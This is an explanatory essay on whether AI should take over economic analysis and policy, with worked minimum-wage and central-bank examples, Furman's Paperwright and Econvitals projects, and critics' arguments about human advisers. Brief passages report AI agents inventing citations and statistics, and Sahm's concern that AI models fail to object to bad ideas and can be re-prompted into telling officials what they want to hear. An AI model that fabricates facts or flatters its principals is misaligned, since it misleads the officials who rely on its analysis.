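# Letting AI run an economy: the case for and against delegating economic analysis and policy to AI

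## What it means to delegate economics to AI

Delegating economics to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that an economist or official would otherwise handle, with or without human review. The task can be as small as cleaning a table of wages or as large as deciding what a country's factories make. Economists and central banks already delegate many small tasks. How much more they should delegate depends on the kind of work, because describing an economy, advising a minister and setting a tax go wrong in different ways.

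The work falls roughly into seven steps: describing data, forecasting, estimating what a policy does, building a model of the economy, recommending a policy, setting a policy instrument within limits, and directing production. A policy instrument is something a government or central bank sets directly, such as a tax rate or an interest rate. Real jobs can span several steps, but most of the disagreement about AI in economics is about how far along this list to delegate.

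### The systems that would do the work

Most AI systems that economists now use are built on a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The LLM then produces text and computer code by repeating that prediction. *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025), a practical guide for economists, lists the weaknesses of an LLM used only in this way: it cannot revise what it has already produced, it has no information from after its training, and it struggles with long derivations.

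Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a numerical score, and training adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers apply this to LLMs to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and catch some of their own errors. Korinek dates their arrival to September 2024. The same method can train a program to set a tax inside a simulated economy, a computer model in which artificial households, firms or officials interact under chosen rules. In both uses the system learns whatever raises the score, so it will behave badly if the score is poorly chosen.

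An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, data sources and the web. If an economist asks what a higher minimum wage did to employment, a simple chatbot writes a few paragraphs based on its training. An agent can download the employment figures, clean them, write a statistical program, run it, fix it when it crashes and draft a report with charts. In August 2025, Korinek advised economists to treat agents as a professor treats research assistants, planning the work beforehand and checking the results closely, because an early mistake can pass unnoticed through later stages into the final text. Agents have improved a lot since then, but this risk remains in long tasks.

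### From describing an economy to modelling it

In an invented region, 100,000 people earn the minimum wage of $12 an hour, and the government is considering raising it to $13.

Describing the data means establishing who these people are, where they work and how their pay has changed. To do this, an AI system might sort millions of payroll records into categories. This is the easiest step to check, because anyone who doubts the result can sort two hundred random records by hand. It still involves some judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a waiter who earns $9 an hour plus tips belongs in the count, and that decision affects every later calculation.

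A forecast goes further and estimates how many low-paid jobs the region will have next year. Anyone can check it once the year is over, and after enough years the forecaster has a record. A forecaster can build a good record without understanding why jobs come and go. Forecasting is also perhaps where AI systems have the clearest claim to match economists. The governor of the Czech National Bank gave a lecture titled *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*.

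Estimating the effect of the raise is a harder kind of problem than forecasting. The effect is the difference between employment with the raise and employment without it, in the same place at the same time, and only one of these ever happens. Economists estimate the other, often by using a neighbouring region that left its minimum wage unchanged. They can disagree about which neighbour, years and workers to include, and defensible choices can give different answers. Anyone can check a forecast once the year is over, but nobody can check an estimate this way, so an AI system that produces estimates cannot build up the same sort of record, and readers have to judge it by its methods.

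Even a correct estimate covers only past raises, and the government wants to know about one it has not tried. To predict its effects, an economist builds a model, an explicit account of how firms and workers make their choices, and changes the policy in the model to see how they respond. Economists do this because relationships seen in past data can break down when policy changes, since people change their behaviour in response. The American economist Robert Lucas set out this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976.

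Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 3,000 of the region's minimum-wage workers are full-time cashiers, and that each could be replaced by a self-service till that lasts ten years. At the old wage, a till would cost a shop $7,000 more over those ten years than keeping the cashier, so no shop buys one. A raise of $1 an hour adds $2,000 to the yearly cost of a cashier who works 2,000 hours.

In the past, the government raised the minimum wage by $1 about once a decade, then left it unchanged while inflation eroded the raise. Shops came to expect this, so they estimated that a cashier would cost an extra $2,000 in the first year, then $1,500, $1,000, $500 and nothing after that, for a total of $5,000. Because this was less than $7,000, they kept their cashiers. An analyst who studies the record, human or AI, will correctly find that a $1 raise eliminates no jobs.

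Now the government acts on the finding. It raises the wage by $1 and, since raises seem harmless, promises to lift it in line with prices every year from then on. A cashier now costs an extra $2,000 a year for ten years, or $20,000 in total. Every shop buys a till, and 3,000 cashiers lose their jobs. The raise is $1, as before, but shops now expect the wage to keep up with prices. The old data can't show how shops respond to such a promise, because no government had ever made one.

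Knowing the price of a till and how shops weigh it against wages would have helped a great deal. A larger dataset from the same decades would not have, nor would a system better at finding patterns in it. An AI system may be able to find those things out and build the model, but the answer then depends on the model's assumptions about how shops decide, which can also be wrong. The critique does not invalidate every estimate. A small change of a familiar kind may leave expectations roughly where they were, so the old relationship still works well enough. The risk of error grows with the novelty of the policy, and governments most want advice on novel policies.

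### Recommending a policy, and the objective function

Suppose the model is right about the tills. After the raise, 97,000 workers keep their jobs and gain $2,000 a year each, or $194 million. The other 3,000 each lose a job that paid $24,000, and if none of them finds work within the year, they lose $72 million. This ignores what the raise costs shop owners and customers. If a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it, the government should go ahead. But a minister might think that a dollar lost by someone who loses a job matters as much as three dollars gained by someone who keeps one. The losses then count as $216 million, more than the $194 million in gains, and the government should not go ahead.

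No amount of data on tills or cashiers can settle whether the right weight is one or three. But when a government asks an AI system to recommend for or against the raise, instead of asking for an estimate, the system has to use some weight, whether or not anybody writes it down.

Economists write such weights into an objective function, a formula that scores economic outcomes and so states what a policymaker is trying to achieve. The standard one for a central bank measures loss, so that a lower score is better:

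L = (inflation − target)² + λ × (output gap)²

Here L is the loss. Inflation is the yearly percentage rise in prices, and the target is the rate the bank aims for, which is 2 per cent at the European Central Bank (ECB). The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's production is above or below the level it can sustain without pushing inflation up or down. λ (lambda) is the weight on the output gap relative to inflation. If it is zero, only inflation affects the loss, and if it is one, a one-point output gap adds as much to the loss as a one-point miss on inflation. Because the terms are squared, a miss in either direction adds to the loss, and a two-point miss adds four times as much as a one-point miss.

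Suppose inflation is 3 per cent, the target is 2 and the output gap is zero. If the bank leaves its interest rate alone and nothing else changes, the loss is 1. If it raises the rate, its economists expect inflation of 2.2 per cent and an output gap of −1.5, for a loss of 0.04 + 2.25λ. With λ at 0.25, that loss is about 0.60, so the bank should raise the rate. With λ at 1, it is 2.29, so the bank should leave the rate alone. The two choices give equal losses when λ is roughly 0.43. Two central banks with the same forecasts and the same model could therefore make opposite decisions without either being mistaken.

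The formula also leaves out a great deal, including who loses work when output falls and whether any banks fail. These count only if somebody adds a term for them. A human committee can set interest rates without ever agreeing on λ, but an engineer training an AI system to set them by reinforcement learning has to choose a value for it, because the reward is the loss with its sign reversed.

### Setting an instrument and directing production

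A parliament could pass a law that lets an AI system raise the minimum wage each year by anything from zero to 4 per cent, without an official approving each change. Many American states already raise their minimum wages every year by a formula tied to consumer prices. A shop owner can work out that formula by hand, but even the builders of a trained AI system may have trouble predicting its next decision. An owner deciding whether to buy a till would then have to guess what the system will do. The Lucas critique would apply here too, because data from the years when ministers set the wage would be a poor guide to how shops respond when an AI sets it.

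An official who spots an error in a recommendation can reject it before it affects anyone's pay, but when the system sets the wage itself, the error is corrected only after it has reached pay packets. Limits on the size of each change slow the damage but don't prevent it, since four mistaken raises of 4 per cent in a row compound to about 17 per cent.

Directing production is a much larger step than any of these. A minimum wage sets a floor on pay and leaves shops to decide how to respond. An AI planner would decide how many cashiers each shop has, how many tills the factories make, and who does which job. The minimum wage would lose most of its point, since there would be no independent employers to constrain. Much of the evidence that economists rely on at every earlier step would also lose most of its use, because it consists largely of what firms and workers choose to do at the prices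 they face.

The boundary between advising and deciding is less clear than a list of steps suggests. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, distinguishes an algorithm that classifies millions of data points from one that produces forecasts, scenarios or recommendations that policymakers rely on. Mustacchi argues that the more a system influences which trends and risks a bank takes seriously, the more it shapes the decision, even if only humans have the legal authority to decide. Human oversight is therefore meaningful only if the people involved can understand the output, question it and, where necessary, reject it. That seems right. In the minimum wage example, if the ministry has let go of everyone who could redo the calculation behind the 3,000 lost jobs, it has delegated part of the decision to the AI, even though the minister still formally makes it.

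### What central banks had delegated by December 2026

Central banks show how far delegation has gone, because they control a powerful instrument and publish a fair amount about how they work. On 4 December 2026 the ECB published a speech by its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, titled *The AI opportunity for the euro area and the ECB*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026), the bank's secure environment for LLMs has 4,700 active users and has processed more than 1.7 million requests since the start of the year, almost twice the total for 2025. That is about 360 requests per user, or between one and two each working day, which is steady use but far from AI running the bank. Vujčić also said that the largest productivity gains so far had come from tools built for specific tasks, and that staff review and validate everything the systems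 produce.

Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, gave more detail in a March 2026 speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements. For inflation, the bank uses a quantile regression forest, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision trees to estimate a range of possible outcomes and their likelihoods. Staff use the middle of that range as a benchmark for their short-term projections and the extremes to judge how badly things might turn out. Another tool drafts summaries of the bank's interviews with large companies and proposes numerical scores for them, which has cut the time for each write-up from around an hour to 20 or 30 minutes.

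Nearly all of this is describing, forecasting and drafting. In setting out the bank's plans, Lane said that AI tools can scan and condense large volumes of incoming data and news before meetings of the Governing Council, which sets the euro area's interest rates. The longer-term aim is to build AI into most of the bank's business processes. He said AI "augments rather than replaces" expert judgement. But a digest written for the people who set rates affects what information they see, which is the kind of influence that worries Mustacchi.

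Other central banks vary widely in how they use AI. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* collects examples from official statistics, economic analysis for monetary policy, payment system oversight, and bank supervision. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), central banks' economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2023 and 2024. A survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, suggests that central banks are more hesitant. NDTV reported that it drew on a working group of ten central banks, which together manage roughly $6.5 trillion, and that AI was not a core part of operations at most of them. The banks that had gone furthest with AI were the most cautious about its risks. One participant said that "decisions must remain with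 people".

No central bank appears to have let an AI system set its interest rate. Central banks do not publish everything they do, but a rate decision made without a committee would be hard to hide. This matches the BIS's advice in its first major report on AI, published in June 2024. The BIS urged central banks to use AI to follow the economy in real time but not to let it replace people in setting rates, according to Reuters' *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024).

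### The main positions

Five positions run through the debate over what should come next.

- AI should take over most economic analysis, including estimates of what policies would do, while elected politicians and appointed officials go on making the choices.
- Human economists should remain the advisers and use AI as a tool, because good advice depends on judgement and on somebody who can answer for it.
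- AI should set some instruments itself, such as tax rates or interest rates, within limits that people lay down, because it could respond faster and more consistently than a committee or a parliament.
- AI should plan production in place of markets, because computers can now handle the volume of information that defeated the planners of the twentieth century.
- No AI system could replace markets, however powerful it became, because much of the knowledge a planner would need comes into existence only when people buy and sell.

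## The case for giving AI the analysis

The fullest argument for giving AI the desk work of economic policy, while people still make the decisions, comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama. The CEA advises the president and publishes reports, but it sets no taxes and runs no programmes. In October 2026 Furman told Neil Irwin of the news site Axios that if he ran the CEA today and had to choose between AI systems and 20 staff who had PhDs or would go on to earn them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". His reason, reported in *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026), is that machines are now faster and more reliable than people at most of what the CEA did.

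The remark was badly received, including by many of Furman's friends and former colleagues. On 1 November, Furman (2026) went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. The CEA had about 35 staff when he ran it, and he now thinks about ten people with AI could do most of their work.

### Which tasks AI could take over

Furman doesn't think AI could run the CEA alone, or with only him directing it. Somebody has to go to meetings and talk to reporters and members of Congress. He would also want the remaining staff to talk constantly with economists elsewhere, who could challenge their ideas and supply new ones. But he says such work took up only a fraction of the council's effort. Most of the rest was analysis and writing that staff did on a computer and emailed to the people who needed it.

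His best example is his own first job there, as a junior staffer under President Clinton. He tracked economic data, wrote short memos, worked on the administration's forecast, and helped Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen with their speeches. He believes that AI, directed by senior people, could now do 95 per cent of that job. The other 5 per cent included errands such as fetching Stiglitz a clean tie. If AI did 95 per cent of the work of 20 people in such jobs, one person could do the rest, as long as the remaining tasks didn't have to be done at the same time in different places.

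When Furman returned as chair, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and giving speeches. He says AI can't do that job because of its mix of tasks, not because the chair is cleverer than the junior staffer. The National Economic Council, another group of White House advisers, hires people similar to the CEA's but manages the policy process. Its junior staff run meetings, build coalitions and work with other parts of government to put policies into effect. Furman thinks most of them are safer from AI than many of the CEA's more senior economists, who spend their days on analysis. A government that took his advice would have to look at what each person does rather than simply cut the most junior posts.

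Furman has held both jobs, so his estimate deserves some weight, but nobody has yet tested it by running a CEA with ten people. The estimate also covers only the council's past work. He treats what the council should do in future as a separate and more important question, because it raises whether AI should replace people as well as whether it could. Other veterans of economic policy are less convinced. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, doubts that AI can read a room, and Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asks where senior economists would come from without junior posts, as Irwin reported in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (2026).

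### Econvitals

Furman has also built a free website, Econvitals, that other people can inspect. It tracks the economy, mainly that of the United States, and he opened it to the public on 23 October 2026. He made it in his spare time with a little help from research assistants and a lot from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and used OpenAI's Codex for some cross-checking. One of its tools rates speeches by Federal Reserve officials as hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates) or dovish (leaning towards lower ones) and tracks how each official's views have moved. Banks and consultancies have long paid people to do this. Irwin reckons that analysis on the scale of the whole site used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget.

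Most of this work is describing data, which is easy to check, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked all of it. According to EconoTimes' *Jason Furman Says Econvitals System Has More Than 500,000 Lines of Code* (2026), Furman has not examined the code. He recalled that "it was all vibe coded", meaning he described what he wanted in ordinary language and the AI wrote the program. Claude also writes the site's email briefings, which go out without human review. Any reader can catch a wrong unemployment rate by looking up the official one. But Econvitals also constructs some of its own measures, including one of underlying inflation, and an error in those could go unnoticed for months.

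Limited checking is acceptable for a free website that describes itself as a work in progress, but a president's advisers would have to check more. Any comparison with human staff should include the cost of that checking.

### From one sentence to a 90-page paper

Furman has also tried to automate estimating the effects of policies. In August 2026 he built Paperwright, a system in which Claude turns a short prompt into a complete economics paper, usually in two to ten hours. On the morning of 18 November he typed one sentence asking how the increase in the UK's minimum wage had affected jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later, after teaching a class and having lunch, he had a 90-page paper. He recounted this in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), a podcast from the Technology Policy Institute.

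Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* describes how Claude begins by finding a question worth asking. A sentence about the UK minimum wage leaves nearly everything open, including which increase to study, which workers to follow and for how long. So Claude reads the existing research, settles on a more precise question and gathers the data.

The effect of raising the minimum wage is hard to measure in the UK because the wage applies nationwide, which leaves no neighbouring region without the raise for comparison. Economists often compare places where the raise affected many workers with places where it affected few. As an invented example, suppose a raise lifts pay for 20 per cent of workers in one town and 5 per cent in another, and employment then grows by 1 per cent in the first town and 2 per cent in the second. If the towns were otherwise alike, the raise would seem to have reduced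 employment growth in the first town by about a percentage point. But if a factory there closed that year, the raise may have had no effect. Somebody has to decide which towns make a fair comparison, and in Paperwright, Claude makes this kind of decision without human supervision.

Claude writes down how it will analyse the data before it sees any results, and the system time-stamps the plan. This guards against the temptation, familiar to human economists, to try twenty comparisons and report the one with the most interesting answer. An earlier Paperwright paper about US government debt shows the plan's effect. Claude had planned to measure how markets react when the Treasury announces an unexpected borrowing amount. The test failed because the Treasury's guidance signals the amount beforehand, which left almost no surprise to measure, and the finished paper reports the failure in full.

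Claude next runs the analysis and drafts the paper, which then goes to simulated referees, AI stand-ins for the anonymous experts who vet papers for journals. Claude then checks every number, quotation and citation against its source, and the system holds back any paper with a number it can't trace. The system produces the paper and a replication package, which contains the scripts and a record of where the data came from, so that someone else can rerun the work.

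Paperwright probably has its clearest advantage over people in tracing numbers. Few economists would check every figure in 90 pages against its source, and fewer would stay careful to the end. The simulated referees are a weaker safeguard. Claude both writes the paper and runs the review, so if it judges a comparison fair when writing, it may well do the same when reviewing.

Furman had posted five Paperwright papers by late November, including a 65-page paper on whether data centres raise electricity prices. Claude worked out when each of 182 American counties got its first data centre and found no detectable change in household prices over the following six years. Its central estimate was a fall of about 0.4 per cent. The paper includes the caveat that its fuller set of checks rules out only falls of more than about 5 per cent and rises of more than about 4.5 per cent. A monthly bill of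 $150 could therefore have risen by almost $7, which a household would notice. An official who read only "no detectable change" would be too confident in the result, though the same is true of many papers by people.

The prompt for that paper ran to about 200 words. It named the price data to use, suggested dating each data centre from the air permits for its backup generators, and specified the statistical methods. Nobody intervened afterwards, but the prompt already contained an expert's choices. The minimum wage run is therefore the better test of what the system can do with little guidance, while the data centre paper is closer to how a ministry would sensibly use it.

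Furman warns that nobody has verified or edited the papers he has posted, and that they may contain mistakes. He considers such papers decent and AI's briefings and blog posts better. Irwin thinks the papers wouldn't win a young economist tenure but calls them remarkably competent given how little human effort went into them. That may be enough for the CEA, because a government mostly needs its economists to answer familiar kinds of questions competently and on short deadlines.

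AI's rapid improvement is part of the case for giving it the analysis. In August 2025, Korinek reported that agents could split a research question into parts, search hundreds of sources and finish a literature review in under an hour instead of weeks. But he also found that they still invented citations and statistics, that small changes to a prompt could disrupt their work, and that they were not yet capable of independent investigation. Furman, who built Paperwright a year later, attributes reports of invented facts to outdated or incompetent use, and says that work checked by fact-checking agents is "completely reliable". Five unverified papers cannot support a claim that strong. Still, assessments of these systems from mid-2025 need to be revisited.

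### When an AI memo is worth the risk of error

AI analysis can be worth using even if it contains some errors. That depends on how much money it saves, how much risk it adds and how much a mistake would cost. The figures in the example below are illustrative.

A ministry needs a memo. A staff economist would spend 40 hours on it at $100 an hour, for a total of $4,000, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the result contains a serious error, such as putting the job losses from a policy at 300 when they would be 3,000. An AI system can write the memo for $50. An economist then spends five hours checking it, which brings the total to $550, and a 2.5 per cent chance of a serious error remains. If E is what a serious error would cost the country, the expected costs are:

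Staff memo: $4,000 + 0.02 × E

AI memo: $550 + 0.025 × E

The AI memo saves $3,450 and adds half a percentage point of risk. The saving equals the added expected loss when 0.005 × E = $3,450, or E = $690,000. Below that value, the ministry should use the AI memo, and above it, the staff memo.

Suppose the memo explains last month's employment figures, and a mistake would cost $20,000 in corrections and wasted time. The expected cost is $4,400 with staff and $1,050 with AI, so the ministry should delegate. If the memo will instead decide whether a new tax goes ahead, and a mistake would cost $10 million, the expected cost is $204,000 with staff and $250,550 with AI. Using AI would save $3,450 on producing the memo but raise the total expected cost by $46,550. On these numbers, AI should do the routine work, which makes up most of the total, and people should write the few memos where a mistake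 would be very expensive.

Furman's claim about reliability would overturn that division. He says that AI, "if done properly", is now better than any human at getting facts right. Suppose half of the staff economist's 2 per cent chance of a serious error comes from factual errors, such as reading the wrong row of a table, and half from errors of judgement, such as comparing the wrong towns. If the AI memo has no factual errors and its judgement is as good as the economist's, its chance of a serious error is 1 per cent. AI is then both cheaper and safer, so there is no threshold above which staff are the better choice, and its advantage grows with the stakes. For the $10 million tax decision, the expected cost is $100,550 with AI and $204,000 with staff.

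But this follows only if the AI's judgement is reliable. If its rate of judgement errors alone is 2.5 per cent, the threshold is back at $690,000 even though every fact in the memo is right. In this example, the AI memo is safer only while the AI makes errors of judgement less than twice as often as the economist. Judgement therefore decides which memo is safer, but it is the risk Furman has said least about. His claim is about facts, which are also what Paperwright checks most thoroughly.

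A ministry could also spend some of the saving on more checks. Ten more hours of an economist's time would bring the cost of the AI memo to $1,550. If the economist caught two in five of the remaining errors, the risk would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent, and the AI memo would again be the better choice however much was at stake. The ministry would find it hard to know in advance whether the economist would catch that many, since the errors that remain after a first check tend to be the hard ones to find.

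The comparison also depends on how often people make mistakes, and the evidence on this supports Furman. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (2026), Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro had an LLM rerun the calculations behind articles in five economics journals. Across 4,452 replication packages, it flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be as small as a wrong digit in an appendix table, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of published economics is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that Refine, an AI tool that reviews economics papers, found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed. That figure comes from one of Refine's creators, who has an interest in it. Even if the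 true rates are much lower, AI shouldn't be held to the standard of a human analyst who almost never makes mistakes, especially since a memo that a tired staffer writes overnight gets far less scrutiny than a journal article.

### Fewer economists, or more economics

Using AI for analysis doesn't necessarily reduce the need for economists. Casey Mulligan, who served on the CEA in President Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, has built AI tools at two federal offices. He says that once the offices could do research better and faster, demand for it rose so much that they needed more economists. Irwin connects this to the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

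In the memo example, AI cuts the economist's time from 40 hours to five. An office that used to write 100 memos a year would have to write more than 800 before it needed extra economists. If checking adds ten hours per memo, the number falls to about 267. Output could grow that much if officials had been going without analysis because it took too long to finish before a decision. Mulligan gives no figures for either office, so his experience shows that growth in demand can exceed the saving in labour, but not how often it will. It doesn't contradict Furman, who asks how many people it would take to reproduce what the CEA did a decade ago, because Mulligan's offices took on more work.

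The broader data show a small decline in the use of research assistants. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) examined all 11,718 working papers issued from 2018 to October 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American research network. The share that thanked a research assistant fell from 40 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 37 per cent after it. Authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage points less often after the release. AI may not be the reason, because outside the NBER's small series on methods, the fall did not occur where authors disclosed using AI.

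Disclosure is a poor guide to how much economists use AI, though. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that about one paper in twenty disclosed using AI, while a commercial detector found at least one passage of apparently AI-written text in roughly a quarter of NBER papers. Goldsmith-Pinkham had earlier found little evidence of a boom in the number of economics papers, so academic economists don't seem to have responded to cheaper research as Mulligan's offices did, at least not yet. Papers come out long after the work behind them, and Wallsten cautions that his data may not show the effects of the newest tools. Wallsten's own study may be a better sign of where research is going, since Claude carried it out under his direction and ChatGPT ran an independent replication.

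## The case for keeping human economists as advisers

Several economists with experience of policy work objected to Furman's remark that he would choose AI systems over 20 staff. They argue that a president gets more than memos from a staff of economists, and would lose those other benefits by replacing them. They mostly don't address whether AI can write a competent memo.

### Fitting advice to the president

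Bernstein, President Biden's CEA chair, describes the council's work as "highly bespoke". In a post that Irwin quotes, he says that people in the White House care more about how a jobs or inflation report fits the administration's story, its agenda and "the president's trip today to Iowa" than about how markets will react. A president wants to know the market reaction too, but any bank analyst could tell him that. Bernstein thinks that reading the room is the skill that matters most there, and that AI is bad at it and probably always will be.

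Suppose that on the morning of the Iowa trip, new figures show inflation falling. The president is about to address farmers whose fertiliser costs have jumped, and last week the agriculture secretary promised them help that hasn't arrived. A general summary would lead with the inflation figures, but a good adviser would put fertiliser first and warn the president against boasting about inflation.

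An AI system could probably do the same if somebody gave it the president's schedule and the secretary's promise. Much of the information that makes advice bespoke is missing from a system only because nobody has supplied it. Some is harder to supply, such as the fact that the president stopped listening at the second chart, but the people who attend meetings, whom Furman would keep, could pass on what they saw. Bernstein's argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping the chair and a few colleagues than for keeping analysts who rarely attend. It also depends on what AI can do, a subject on which Bernstein calls himself "far from an AI expert", and it will weaken if the systems get better at tailoring advice.

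Advisers whose advice fits the president's agenda risk slipping into telling him what he wants to hear.

### Advisers who say no

Claudia Sahm, who worked under Furman at the CEA, thinks the council's most important job is stopping bad ideas. She argued this in a Bloomberg Opinion column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”，奥巴马前顾问引爆论战* (2026). Her best-known example is Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was to write a memo, as a CEA staff member in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs.

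Sahm argues that AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, while people do, though some are better placed to do so than others. Presidents choose the CEA's chair and members partly because they share the president's outlook. Many staff economists are on leave from a university or on loan from the Federal Reserve or a government department. These economists have less to lose by saying no, and in Sahm's experience they say it more often. She also found that junior staff, who hadn't yet absorbed every doctrine of economics, were often the best at noticing that something was wrong, though they usually showed it with a puzzled look rather than a memo.

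The argument seems stronger for the economists on leave than for the juniors. A professor with a job to go back to risks less by annoying the chair than a 23-year-old who needs the chair's recommendation for a PhD programme. Sahm's evidence on both groups is her own experience, and people remember the memos that stopped bad ideas better than those that stopped good ones.

The obvious reply is that an office could have an AI system write the best case against every proposal for a few dollars each, and the system would have no career to protect. Today's models would surely object to atomic bombs in Panama. If Sahm means that AI can't spot bad ideas, that is a claim about capability, and it is probably already too strong.

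But the White House would control the system. A CEA chair who disliked the system's objection could reword the request and have a friendlier memo within minutes, and nobody else would have to see the first one. An economist on leave from a university remembers the first memo, can refuse to write the second, and can talk about it after returning to the university. This difference doesn't shrink as AI becomes more capable, and a system that follows instructions better may even make the friendlier memo easier to get. A rule that the president must see every objection would help, but the same White House would have to enforce it.

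The number of staff matters too. Suppose each person has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw and speaking up, independently of the others. With 35 people, the chance that at least one will is about 97 per cent. With ten, it is 65 per cent. If an AI reviewer catches 60 per cent of the flaws those ten miss, the chance rises only to 86 per cent. To match the larger staff, the AI would have to catch about 93 per cent of them. Running the same model ten times would help less than adding ten people, because copies of a model tend to miss the same things. Economists who learned from the same textbooks also miss the same things, so 97 per cent is too high, and this is one reason to value the juniors' puzzled looks. Furman would have his remaining staff test their ideas on outside economists. For a published report, that could more than make up for the smaller staff, but a White House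 often can't show outsiders a plan it hasn't announced.

Sahm's other example is a question from the president. A magazine writer had described himself as one of the nearly half of Americans who could not find $400 for an emergency without borrowing or selling something, a figure from a Federal Reserve survey. The president wanted to know how this could still be true in the seventh year of a recovery. The CEA's economists searched every dataset they could find, wrote several memos and discussed the question repeatedly with senior staff and the president, but they had no good explanation. Sahm says AI would have sped up the data work but could not have written a better answer, because nobody had one at the time.

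That last step doesn't follow, because AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Furman's essay mentions that AI threatens mathematicians more than scholars in many other fields. A proof is easier to check than an explanation of why households have no savings, so AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to economics, but it does show that AI can sometimes answer questions that have no known answer.

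Sahm's later work does more to support her case. She kept thinking about the question and went on to run the survey that includes it. Her best-known work, the Sahm rule, also grew out of her years at the CEA and the Fed. The Long View, an investing podcast, describes it as an automatic trigger for stimulus payments in recessions. The rule depends only on how far the unemployment rate has risen above its recent low, so anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate it. Creating it was harder, because it took someone who had spent years on the problem and wanted such a rule.

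### Junior posts as training

Sahm makes the same point about Furman's own staff, who went on to found the Yale Budget Lab, run economic policy at the Treasury and serve in later administrations. In a post that Irwin quotes, she wrote that "no model does that."

An office that cuts junior posts bears little of this loss. Suppose each of twenty offices employs one junior economist at $100,000 a year, and AI could do the same work for $10,000, including the cost of checking it. Cutting the post saves $90,000 a year, or $450,000 over the five years it takes to train someone. Suppose also that a fully trained economist is worth $1 million more than her pay to her later employers, because she catches errors in AI analysis that others would miss. If she is equally likely to end up at any of the twenty offices, the one that trained her can expect only $50,000 of that, so it gains $400,000 on balance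 by cutting the post. If all twenty offices cut the post, together they save $9 million but lose $20 million.

The CEA is close to this extreme because most of its staff were never permanent government employees and nearly everyone it trained soon left to work elsewhere.

Arrow worked out the underlying idea in a 1962 paper. He argued that people learn only by trying to solve problems and that the benefits spread beyond the firm where they learn. Bove (2026), in *A Nobel economist figured out 60 years ago that people learn best*, reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta have applied this idea to AI. They describe entry-level tasks as "the curriculum" through which workers acquire the skills they need later. They propose taxing profits from automation and subsidizing firms that give junior workers more to do. A government office has no profits to tax, so the nearest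 equivalent would be for a legislature to fund training posts separately from the work the trainees produce.

Trainees may not be able to solve the problem by paying for their own training. The junior in the example should be willing to work for less now, because she could later bargain for part of that $1 million. But AI can do her work for $10,000, so she would have to live on $10,000 a year to keep her post. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this difficulty formally. Beginners in the model work beside an expert to learn skills that nobody can fully write down. They have no savings, and they can't borrow against their future skill because a lender couldn't repossess it, so they can pay only with their labour, which automation makes less valuable.

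Ide also shows that the damage can occur even if junior employment doesn't fall. If AI lets the best experts manage with fewer beginners, the beginners they no longer hire may find jobs with weaker experts, learn less and later teach less. As a junior, Furman learned from Stiglitz and Yellen. If the CEA had replaced him with software and he had gone to a mediocre consultancy, he would probably have learned less, but the employment figures would have been the same.

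AI may also increase the number of juniors trained. If it saves a leading economist enough time to take on more projects, she may train more juniors in total, even with fewer on each project. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better but says there is little direct evidence on who now learns from whom. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* is more cautious still and calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. In economics, the share of papers that thank a research assistant has fallen only slightly so far.

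Economics would also lose a way of choosing researchers. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the market for research assistants who hope to enter PhD programmes, and treats their jobs as a trial period lasting several years. Universities came to rely on these jobs because grades and test scores didn't reliably show who would become a productive researcher. If AI does the assistants' work, admissions committees will need another way to judge applicants.

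All of this assumes that AI becomes good enough to replace juniors but not the seniors who check it. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, finds it "very, very empowering" that a senior person no longer has to depend on anyone. But in what she calls "sci fi speculation", she imagines AI going further, with ageing experts leaving no successors and AI systems becoming the source of new ideas. She thinks this looks like a disaster that social policy needs to address now.

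If AI could check AI as well as any person, the missing seniors would do much less harm, at least to accuracy. But offices have to decide whether to train juniors before they know whether it can. Someone who starts as a junior in 2027 might be ready to supervise others in the late 2030s. In the example, training her costs $450,000 and yields $1 million if seniors are still needed, so it is worth the money for the twenty offices together if the chance that they will be needed is above 45 per cent. That threshold will vary with the numbers, but offices can justify training people without being certain that AI will stall.

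### Designing jobs that people can learn from

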